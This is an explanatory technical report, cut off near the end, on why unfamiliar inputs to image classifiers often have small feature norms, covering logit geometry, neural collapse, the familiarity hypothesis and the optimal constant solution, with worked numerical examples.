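# Feature norms and unfamiliar inputs: why they often fall near the origin of feature space, and when they do not

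## What is a feature norm, and what lies near the origin?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or fox. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. Just before its last step, the network has reduced the image to a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the feature vector. This vector marks a point in a space with one axis per number. The feature norm is the distance from that point to the origin, where every number is zero.

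In many trained classifiers, images unlike the training data tend to have smaller feature norms than images like it. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs will often produce a longer feature vector for a photograph of a cat than for one of a lorry. Engineers use this difference to detect inputs that a classifier should not classify, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it. The pattern has exceptions, including some cases where the unfamiliar images have larger norms.

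### From an image to class scores

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) starts from a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, sums the products, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A popular function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The feature vector, h, is the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

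The length of a feature vector (h₁, h₂, …, hₘ) can mean its L2 norm or its L1 norm. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance from the origin, the square root of h₁² + h₂² + … + hₘ². The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, |h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the activity is spread over many coordinates. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. In this report, "norm" alone means the L2 norm.

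The final layer holds one weight vector w for each class. The score for class c, its logit, is the dot product of w_c and h (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results), plus a bias if the layer has one. Leaving the bias aside, the same number has a geometric form, which Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, take as their starting point:

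logit_c = w_c · h = ‖w_c‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ_c

Here ‖w_c‖ is the length of the class weight vector w_c, ‖h‖ is the feature norm, and θ_c is the angle between w_c and h. The weight length and the angle can differ from class to class, but the feature norm is the same for every class. Doubling it doubles every logit and the gaps between logits, without changing the ranking of the classes.

The gaps matter because of the next step, softmax, which turns logits into probabilities:

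p_c = exp(logit_c) / [exp(logit_1) + … + exp(logit_K)]

The softmax probabilities are all positive and sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The largest probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the largest logit is the maximum logit score. Both are simple measures of how familiar an input is.

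Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, summed or averaged over the training images. Training commonly adds weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Hanada explains that this penalty keeps weights small if they do little to reduce the main loss. The usual measure of success is closed-set accuracy, the share of new images from the training classes that the network classifies correctly.

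### Three classes, 120 degrees apart

Suppose a classifier has three classes, no biases and a three-dimensional feature space. Its three class weights are vectors of length 1 that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A feature vector h that points in the same direction as the class 1 weight makes an angle of 0 degrees with that weight and 120 degrees with the other two. The cosines are therefore 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the top softmax probability is 1 / (1 + 2e^(−1.5‖h‖)).

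| Feature vector | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Norm 10, towards class 1 | 10, −5, −5 | 0.9999994 for class 1 |
| Norm 2, towards class 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 |
| Norm 0 (the origin) | 0, 0, 0 | one third each |
| Norm 10, midway between classes 1 and 2 | 5, 5, −10 | 0.5, 0.5, almost 0 |
| Norm 10, straight up from the table | 0, 0, 0 | one third each |

As the vector shrinks to zero without changing direction, the classifier's output goes from near certainty to an even split. The last vector is as long as the first but also gives an even split, because it is orthogonal (at right angles) to all three weight vectors. A low norm is therefore sufficient but not necessary for an uncertain output.

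Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proved the general version of the third row, that a zero feature vector gives every class the same probability in a network without biases in its last layer. They also noted that other points with this property may exist in any subspace orthogonal to all the class weights. This subspace is large in real networks. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has 512 features, so with ten classes the subspace has at least 502 dimensions.

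Biases make the class probabilities at the origin only slightly unequal. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, examined ResNets on four standard image datasets and found that the bias vector had a length between 0.05 and 0.35. With biases that small, no class can be more than about 1.6 times as probable as another at the origin.

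The example also shows why training lengthens features. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class 1 is 1.10 at norm 0, 0.095 at norm 2 and about 0.0000006 at norm 10. The loss never quite reaches zero, so lengthening a feature vector that already points the right way always lowers it further. Yu and colleagues make this argument for both features and class weights, since lengthening either enlarges the logits. Weight decay counteracts this growth. It shortens the class weights directly and limits the features through the weights of the earlier layers that compute them.

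These lengths mean little except in comparison with other norms from the same network. Doubling every feature vector and halving every class weight would leave the logits unchanged. The norm needed for a confident prediction also depends on the number of classes. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, worked a similar example with unit-length weights at least 90 degrees apart. By their approximate formula, a correctly aligned feature needs a norm of about 4.3 to reach a probability of 0.9 among ten classes, and about 9.1 among a thousand.

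### Neural collapse

Long training tends to produce the 120-degree arrangement. If training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training images, the features and class weights form a very regular pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues were the first to observe, according to *MahaVar* (2026). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists its four parts. The features of each class shrink onto their class mean. The class means, once one subtracts the average of all features, become equally long and equally spaced in angle. Each class weight lines up with the mean of its class. Finally, the network picks the class whose mean is nearest. With C classes, the means are the corners of a simplex, a regular figure in C − 1 dimensions, according to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026).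 For three classes this is an equilateral triangle, whose corners are 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre. Full collapse takes very long training, but *MahaVar* notes that the trend towards it appears earlier and in many kinds of network. The equal lengths are distances from the average of all features, which need not be the origin. The pattern also describes only training images, so it does not by itself determine where the features of an unfamiliar image will lie.

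### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is familiar, or in-distribution (ID), if it comes from the same distribution and the same classes as the training data, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), otherwise. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of difference. Under semantic shift, the image shows something outside the training classes, such as a selfie uploaded to a food classifier. Under covariate shift, the classes are the same but the images look different, as when sketches replace photographs. Most work on detection concerns semantic shift, because a classifier has no correct label for a new class, whereas people usually want it to handle a change of style.

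Open-set recognition is the task of correctly classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting all other inputs. Yang and colleagues regard it as the same problem as OOD detection in ordinary classification, but with different conventions. Open-set researchers typically split one dataset, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding out four. OOD detection researchers pair two datasets, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) for training and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) as the unfamiliar set. Open-set researchers have also tended to discourage training on examples from outside the target classes, though Dhamija and colleagues use such examples. They call them known unknowns, to distinguish them from unknown unknowns, which appear only at test time.

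Some unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect than others. The usual scheme, which *DisCoPatch* (2025) follows, defines a near shift as a slight change of meaning and a far shift as a change in both meaning and visual domain. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) classes CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, as near and images of handwritten digits or house numbers as far. The boundary is partly a convention. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Ding and colleagues class the nature photographs of iNaturalist as far, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists them as near.

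### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, such as its feature norm, and accepts the input as familiar if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose two of twenty familiar images have norms of 3 and 6, and the other eighteen have norms above 10. Five unfamiliar images have norms of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. A threshold of 6 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images, or 95%, and one of the five unfamiliar images, the one with norm 8. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95), for which lower is better, is therefore 20%.

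The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. The example has 100 such pairs. The eighteen long vectors score higher in all 90 of their comparisons, the image with norm 6 in four of five, and the image with norm 3 in two of five. The total is 96 of 100, so the AUROC is 96%, where chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. A detector can have a high AUROC even when its threshold lets through a fifth of the unfamiliar inputs.

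FPR95 can also mislead because not every study defines it the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) warns that some studies fix the share of unfamiliar inputs caught at 95% and report the share of familiar ones lost. Catching at least 95% of five unfamiliar images means catching all five, so the threshold must rise above 8. The detector then rejects two of the twenty familiar images, which gives it an FPR95 of 10% under this definition.

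Results in practice are much worse than in this toy case. Ding and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet-1K's thousand classes with ordinary cross-entropy. With MSP as the score, AUROC was 85.2% and FPR95 was 51.5% on far shifts, compared with 76.0% and 65.7% on near shifts.

### Short vectors for strange inputs

The earliest of these reports came from face recognition. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (2016), Parde, Castillo and colleagues ranked about 24,500 face images by distance from the origin and found that blurred, covered or unidentifiable faces were closest to it. Ranjan and colleagues made a similar observation about hard samples in face verification in 2017. These inputs were mostly poor images of faces, but in 2018 Dhamija and colleagues extended the observation to new classes. Their digit classifier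 often produced smaller feature norms for unknown characters than for digits. In one experiment, the norms averaged about 32 for unknown characters and 95 for digits.

More recent work describes the same tendency. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two features, so that they could plot the feature space, and saw the house numbers of SVHN gather near the origin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reports a separation in the L1 norm too. The norm gap is the difference between the typical norms of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The two distributions overlap, and the gap can fail to appear. Yu and colleagues found that unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block of layers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so norms taken there separated the two groups poorly. Not every published gap bears on ordinary training. For instance,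 the clear gap in *BootOOD* (2025) comes from a network whose training explicitly encouraged short vectors for unfamiliar inputs.

Where the norm gap does arise under plain cross-entropy, an explanation must cover why unfamiliar inputs so often produce *short* vectors, which is more specific than why they produce low confidence. Ding and colleagues point out that the features of unfamiliar inputs could have ended up in other sparsely populated regions, such as the boundaries between classes. In the three-class example, a long vector midway between two classes is uncertain, and so is a long vector at right angles to all the weights. Ordinary training also computes its loss only on familiar images, so nothing in that loss directly encourages uncertainty about anything else.

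## What is missing from the features of an unfamiliar input?

An unfamiliar image may have a short feature vector because it contains few of the patterns the network has learned to detect, which leaves many coordinates close to zero. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed this in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* to explain why the maximum logit score detects new classes so well. They hypothesize that the score depends mainly on the absence of familiar features in a new object, and little on the presence of new ones.

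Outlier detection works differently on ordinary tables of measurements. Their example is Fisher's iris data, which covers three species of flower. Someone who had measured only versicolor and virginica would spot a setosa at once by its much shorter petals, because petal length is a useful measurement for any iris. A network's features, however, are trained to separate the known classes and may not respond to whatever is distinctive about a new one.

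Suppose a network has three features, for fur, whiskers and pointed ears, each with a weight of 1 for the class "cat". A cat activates all three at strength 3, which gives a logit of 9 and a feature norm of 5.2. A lorry activates only the ear feature, at strength 1, because of a corner of its roof. Its logit and norm are both 1. Its wheels affect neither number, since no feature responds to wheels. Real features are rarely this tidy, and a single one may respond to a complicated combination of patterns.

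### Counting activations and blurring objects

The most direct evidence about the norm comes from counting strong activations. Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet, a network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the six known classes averaged about 10 activations above a threshold of 1, while images from the four novel classes averaged about 6. Images from the known classes had more activations above every threshold except the very lowest. The novel images' shorter feature vectors therefore contain fewer strong activations on average.

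This count doesn't show whether the missing activations concern the object or its background. To find out, the two researchers used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with an outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. Only 3,794 PASCAL images suited the experiment, so they added about 295,000 training images from matching ImageNet classes. They then copied the test images and heavily blurred the object in each copy, leaving the background sharp. A feature whose activation changes between the two versions must depend at least partly on the object. A feature whose activation stays the same may still depend on the object, because a response to the object's outline alone might survive the blurring.

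They called a feature a presence feature for a class if blurring lowered its activation by more than 0.02 on average, and an absence feature if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. A ReLU network can build an absence feature by subtracting the response to some pattern from a large positive bias. Each kind of feature can have a positive or negative weight for the class, which gives four types. If a novel object affects the features as blurring does, most of the fall in the logit should come from presence features with positive weights and absence features with negative weights.

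| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Class weight | Effect of blurring on the logit | Fall in the logit for image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Lowers it | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Lowers it | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Raises it | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Raises it | 0.130 |

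Image 838, in the last column, had the lowest maximum logit of all the novel images. A feature's contribution to a logit is its activation times its class weight. For each feature, Dietterich and Guyer took the average contribution on known images of the class and subtracted the contribution on image 838, then summed the differences within each feature type. Positive presence features account for 83% of the total across the four types.

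The same type explained nearly all the variation across the 857 novel images. Among the novel images with the highest maximum logits, the effect changed sign, and these objects activated the positive presence features more strongly than known images did on average. Detection accuracy followed the same curve, and the novel objects that the detector missed were the ones with the familiar features.

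This result is partly arithmetic, because a logit is a sum of such contributions and an image with a very low logit must have lost some. Features with positive weights supply much of a known image's logit in the first place. The blurring also shows that the lost contributions come from features tied to the object. A feature whose class weight is near zero counts for almost nothing in the decomposition, however strongly the novel object activates it. The detector in this experiment was weak, with an AUROC of only 67%.

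### Testing the hypothesis on other detectors and classes

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance from a feature vector to the nearest class mean after adjusting for how much the features vary and vary together. That method applies the same adjustment for every class, so features that are irrelevant to a class still affect the distance. The maximum logit uses only features that carry weight for the class in question. It won on all five of their tests:

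| Known and novel classes from | Maximum logit AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, easy novel classes | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, hard novel classes | 73.2% | 51.5% |

This result depends on the set-up, however. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against the house numbers of SVHN. The Mahalanobis method reached 99.1%, and maximum softmax probability only 89.9%. Their version of the Mahalanobis method combined several layers and used 1,000 validation images from each dataset for tuning. The prediction seems most reliable for penultimate-layer features and new classes from the same dataset.

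Another prediction was that training on extra classes would improve novelty detection by producing more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the logits of the ten known classes. The extra classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. They also made many features more specialised. Every feature in the first network was active on at least a fifth of the known images, whereas five features in the second were active on 2% or fewer. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones. The result supports training on extra classes in practice, but it is a weaker test of the hypothesis, since richer training data could improve detection for other reasons too.

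*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) offers some outside support. For a model trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets contain more familiar content than noisy images do, and the paper describes detection as easier when an input contains less of it. For CIFAR-10, cropping unfamiliar images destroys more of their overall structure than resizing them does, and the cropped images were easier to detect. Both comparisons rely on an informal judgement of what counts as familiar content.

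The remaining prediction, about hidden objects, exposes a weakness that comes up below.

### The same gap without class labels

The explanation so far relies on features that help tell classes apart, but Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, also found a norm gap in networks trained without class labels. They used SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning that makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or changing colours. It trains the network to give the two copies vectors that point in the same direction, and to give other images vectors that point elsewhere. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 produced longer vectors for CIFAR-10 test images than for CIFAR-100 images, and the gap grew during training. The vectors came from an extra projection layer after the penultimate layer.

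In a harder set of tests, each network was trained on one class, and all the others counted as unfamiliar. The norm alone gave an average AUROC of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, while cosine similarity to the nearest training image gave 90.1% and 83.2%. The networks were trained with the team's own method, which also teaches them to separate upright images from rotated ones, so plain SimCLR may do less well.

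It is odd that the norm carries any information here, because the loss depends only on the directions of the vectors. Tack and colleagues suspected that lengthening the vectors was an easy way to bring two copies relatively closer together. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, worked out a more exact mechanism. Moving a vector along its own direction doesn't change any cosine, so the training step for that vector is always at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, such a step makes the vector longer. For a vector z whose partner lies at an angle φ, and a learning rate γ, the new length follows from

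‖z_new‖² = ‖z‖² + (γ sin φ / ‖z‖)²

With a starting length of 1, an angle of 60 degrees and a learning rate of 0.5, the step has a length of 0.43 and the vector's length grows to 1.09. Vectors for content that appears often in training get many such steps. In a simulation where one class supplied about half of the data, the next a quarter and so on, the more common classes ended up with longer vectors.

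Real networks also showed the expected gap. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR, and a related method called SimSiam that uses only matching pairs, on CIFAR-10. Vectors for new CIFAR-10 images were slightly shorter than those for the training images, and vectors for CIFAR-100 images were much shorter. The same pattern held when they swapped the datasets. But the derivation treats each vector as free to move by itself, whereas a network computes all of them from shared weights, and in SimSiam the vectors could shrink even without weight decay.

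So the norm gap doesn't require class weights. In these networks, "familiar" must mean something like "common in the training images", which is broader than "useful for recognising a known class".

### Is the common centre the origin?

Huang and colleagues explain the gap by how far features travel during training. Before training, a network with random weights places nearly all images close to one point in feature space. Each training step then changes the weights so as to move the features of the training images. The same change also moves the feature vector F(x) of any other input x, at a speed given by

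dF(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

Here gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector of training image xₘ, and Θ(x, xₘ) measures how similarly the features of x and xₘ respond to changes in the weights. If Θ is small for every training image, F(x) hardly moves. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the features of clothing pictures stayed near the starting point while those of the digits moved away.

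The team calls this point the feature space singularity and estimates it by averaging the features of random noise images. It uses an input's distance from the point as a familiarity score. In a face recognition network, images without faces were nearest to the point, poor images of faces were farther away, and good ones were farthest.

This argument does not imply that the starting point is at the origin. After a ReLU, no coordinate is negative, so a coordinate can average zero only if it is zero for every image. The centre of the unfamiliar features will therefore usually lie some way from the origin. In the CIFAR-10 count, for example, an image with six activations above 1 has a norm of at least 2.4. The two scores can also rank inputs in opposite orders. If the centre is at (2, 2), a feature vector at that point has a distance of 0 and a norm of 2.8, while a vector at the origin has a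 distance of 2.8 and a norm of 0. The first vector is then the less familiar by distance, and the second is the less familiar by norm.

Published plots of feature space don't establish whether unfamiliar inputs fall near the origin. Dietterich and Guyer show several plots in which novel classes occupy the middle, but these are two-dimensional summaries of hundreds of coordinates. Two of the methods they use, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points together and do not preserve the position of the origin. Tack and colleagues warn that their own t-SNE plot doesn't show the true behaviour of the original space. In neural collapse, the centre is the average of all training features, not the origin.

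Evidence that the common centre is near the origin has to come from measured norms or from theory. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) derives an upper bound on the size of the final features for unfamiliar inputs, and argues that these features tend to become very small in deep networks. If so, the common centre would be close to the origin, at least relative to the lengths of familiar vectors.

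### Hidden objects and discarded evidence

A score that falls when familiar features are absent will also fall when something hides them. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with their blurred PASCAL images, treating blur as an extreme form of occlusion. When they compared blurred known objects, such as dogs, with sharp novel ones, such as sofas, AUROC dropped from 67% to 54%, close to chance.

The opposite error is also possible. In a photograph of a dog beside an unknown object, the dog can produce a high logit, so the unknown object goes undetected. They suggested locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also expected, but did not test, that an attacker could easily raise a logit with small deliberate changes to an image.

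In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that the feature vector often contains evidence of novelty that the final layer discards. A feature whose weight for a class is near zero adds almost nothing to that class's logit. This is useful for ordinary classification, because a feature that matters for one class is often irrelevant to another. But an unknown object may activate the features with near-zero weights in ways that no member of the predicted class would.

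They illustrate this with one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). They compared 40 known images of the class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknown ones, but the feature vectors looked different. The COSTARR score separated the groups more clearly, with averages of 0.647 and 0.369. This score multiplies the maximum logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by a measure of the cosine similarity between the image and the average for its predicted class, which uses both the original features and the features multiplied by the class weights.

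COSTARR clearly helps. One performance measure, on which higher is better, combines correct classification of known images with rejection of unknown ones. On NINCO, a dataset built to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes, Hiera-H scored 0.706 with the maximum logit and 0.812 with COSTARR. The evidence for the explanation is less clear. A version that used only the weighted features, without the logit, scored 0.807, and one that used only the original features scored 0.809. Most of the gain in this network therefore seems to come from comparing features with a class average, and little from recovering the attenuated features. In a ResNet-50, the original features mattered much more, scoring 0.681 against 0.365 for the weighted ones. But both reduced versions also chose the class by similarity, so misclassified known images may explain some of that difference.

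COSTARR is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, which concerns what the maximum logit responds to. The unexpected activations still come from learned features, but in combinations that are unusual for the predicted class. Rabinowitz and colleagues consider the norm a less reliable guide, because they see no consistent pattern across published results in whether unknown inputs have longer or shorter feature vectors.

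### Features that training never required

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*: a feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another distribution. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the unfamiliar class. A model can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without features that distinguish cats from dogs, and cats and dogs overlapped heavily in feature space. The Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of 53.7%.

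This is a strong criticism of detectors, but it fits the familiarity hypothesis well. A dog has most of what this network needed to recognise a cat, so little is missing. Dietterich and Guyer draw a comparison with a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens were later almost blind to contours at right angles to those they had grown up with.

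Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar features to estimate how much evidence of unfamiliarity the features contain. No real detector could be trained this way, and the classifier still could not distinguish some unfamiliar images from ImageNet images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

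Choosing the right features is a separate difficulty. Across four ImageNet networks, keeping only the directions that best separated the unfamiliar dataset from familiar data improved the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. In a vision transformer, however, the directions that suited one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, and a detector's designer rarely knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. The feature norm doesn't require this choice because it counts every coordinate equally, but this also means it gives no extra weight to the informative ones.

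Logit-based scores have the same problem, because the network computes its logits from the same features. Across 14 ImageNet networks, such scores had an average FPR95 of more than 60%. They separated images of striped textures from ImageNet images about as well as chance.

Larger models and more varied training data reduce the overlap, consistent with the gain from extra classes on CIFAR-100, but slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested, a DINOv2 model pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on their hardest ImageNet comparison. Dietterich and Guyer suggest training a separate detector to find image regions that contain anything of interest. If the detector picks out a region that activates few of the classifier's learned features, that region would be a candidate for a new object.

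## Why does the signal shrink from layer to layer?

The familiarity hypothesis describes the final feature vector, but a deep network computes that vector in many steps, and an unfamiliar image can lose some of its signal at each one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues traced this loss through the layers in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They first observed that as inputs became less familiar, their networks' predictions often drifted towards one fixed answer, close to the best answer a network could give without using its input.

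### The optimal constant solution

They call this best answer the optimal constant solution (OCS). For training labels y₁, …, y_N and a loss ℓ, it is the constant output c with the lowest average loss:

c* = argmin_c (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

Under cross-entropy, the OCS is the list of label frequencies. Suppose 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 0.7 for "cat" has an average loss of 0.611, the lowest of any constant prediction. Predicting 0.5 for each class gives a loss of 0.693. With ten equally common classes, the OCS is a probability of 0.1 for each.

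Under squared error, the OCS is the average label. The team used this loss for a task in which the network predicts the reward for each possible response to an image. Naming the right class earns 1, naming a wrong class earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, any particular class is right for a tenth of the images, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. An agent that always picks the response with the highest predicted reward will abstain if its predictions are close to the OCS.

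For regression, the team used the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The network predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for a quantity such as a person's age, and the loss is low when the true value is probable under that curve. The OCS is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels. For training ages of 20, 40 and 60, it would be a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 16.3.

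### Eight datasets and a learned measure of shift

The main experiment used eight training datasets. Seven contained images, including CIFAR-10, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, skin lesions, and faces labelled with ages. The eighth contained Amazon reviews. The test sets differed from the training data by having blur or noise, sketches instead of photographs, patients from other countries, or new subclasses of the same classes. The image networks were ResNets and a similar convolutional design, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

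To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the team trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that a test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets look the same, and 1 means perfect separation. The team also measured the distance between each network's predictions and the OCS. They used squared error for the reward task and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, for the others. Over five training runs per dataset, predictions moved closer to the OCS as the score rose. The trend held for all three losses, for images and text, and for both kinds of network.

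The experiment is limited as evidence about unfamiliar inputs in general. All the shifts were covariate shifts, so every test input still had a correct label among the training classes. Most detectors are meant to catch new classes, and the new subclasses were the closest the experiment came to those. The score also measures how distinguishable a test set is, which isn't quite the same as how badly a network will perform on it. As the team points out, a test set containing only one type of training image would score high even if the network performed well on that type. For the Amazon reviews, the team kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection by itself could have moved the predictions towards the OCS.

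Regression experiments suggest that outputs move towards the OCS rather than simply getting smaller. Classifiers with equally common classes cannot distinguish these two explanations, because logits of zero give the classes equal probabilities, which is also the OCS. In networks trained with the Gaussian loss on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, however, the predicted standard deviation *rose* towards the OCS when the digits were rotated or noise was added to the photographs. A shrinking output would have made it fall. This argument assumes that the network outputs the standard deviation itself, as in the paper's notation. If the network produced its logarithm, an output closer to zero could mean a larger standard deviation.

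The reward task avoids that complication. For a familiar image, the ideal outputs for the ten classes are one 1 and nine −4s, a vector of length 12.0. At the OCS they are ten −3.5s, with a length of 11.1. The output can therefore stop distinguishing between classes while its length hardly changes. On noisy pictures of cars, the predicted rewards did approach the OCS, so the shrinkage is in the part of the signal that depends on the input.

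### How low-rank weights filter the input

The proposed mechanism starts from the basic operation of a layer. Layer i receives a vector φᵢ(x), multiplies it by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ and applies a function such as ReLU:

φᵢ₊₁(x) = σ(Wᵢ φᵢ(x) + bᵢ)

A trained weight matrix often has approximately low rank, so it responds strongly to a few directions of its input and weakly to the rest. Training aligns the features of familiar inputs with the strong directions. The features of an unfamiliar input tend to be less aligned with them, so the product Wᵢ φᵢ(x) is smaller. The next layer then receives a smaller vector, which may again be poorly aligned. After enough layers, the output depends mostly on the biases and little on the input.

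Suppose each layer has two coordinates and no biases, and it keeps the first coordinate unchanged and halves the second. A familiar input starts at (4, 3) and an unfamiliar one at (0, 5), so both have length 5.

| Layers passed | Familiar vector | Its length | Unfamiliar vector | Its length | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 5.00 | (0, 5) | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (4, 1.5) | 4.27 | (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | 0.59 |
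| 2 | (4, 0.75) | 4.07 | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (4, 0.375) | 4.02 | (0, 0.625) | 0.63 | 0.16 |

The loss compounds here because each layer shrinks the second coordinate without removing it entirely. If the layers multiplied that coordinate by zero, the unfamiliar vector would become zero at the first layer and the later layers would not change it.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues checked each step in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They first measured the average of ‖Wᵢ φᵢ(x)‖² on shifted inputs and divided it by the same average on the training distribution. In the later layers, this ratio fell consistently as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, and it fell more in deeper layers. The measured quantity, ‖Wᵢ φᵢ(x)‖², is close to a squared feature norm, but it excludes the bias and the activation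 function.

Next they measured how much the features overlapped with the weights. They took the leading singular vectors of a weight matrix, which are the input directions the matrix lengthens most, and calculated the share of a feature vector's squared length that lay along them. The share fell as the shift grew. The same two trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when they tested it on sketches and other artistic renditions. Overlap and norm fall together, as the mechanism predicts. They did not vary the overlap while holding everything else fixed, so the experiments don't show how much of the shrinkage it causes.

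To test the biases, the team set the input of a late layer to zero and computed the output of the rest of the network. This output was close to the OCS for both a cross-entropy network and a reward network. The reward network is the more demanding test, because in a classifier with equally common classes, biases of zero already produce the OCS exactly. For the reward network to output −3.5 for ten responses and 0 for an eleventh, training must have fitted the biases to specific information in the labels.

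Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks learn the OCS before they learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for linear networks with biases, given certain symmetries in the data, and saw the same sequence in convolutional networks, whose outputs approached the OCS early in training and then moved away from it. Convolutional networks without biases also did this on ordinary digit images, which have much in common with one another. When the researchers removed the correlations between classes by placing each class's digits in a separate part of a larger image, the networks no longer did so. These results explain how the biases could reach the OCS, but not why they would stay there for the rest of training.

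### What the theorems establish

The theory in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* concerns a simplified network with L layers, ReLU activations and no biases:

f(W; x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁ x))

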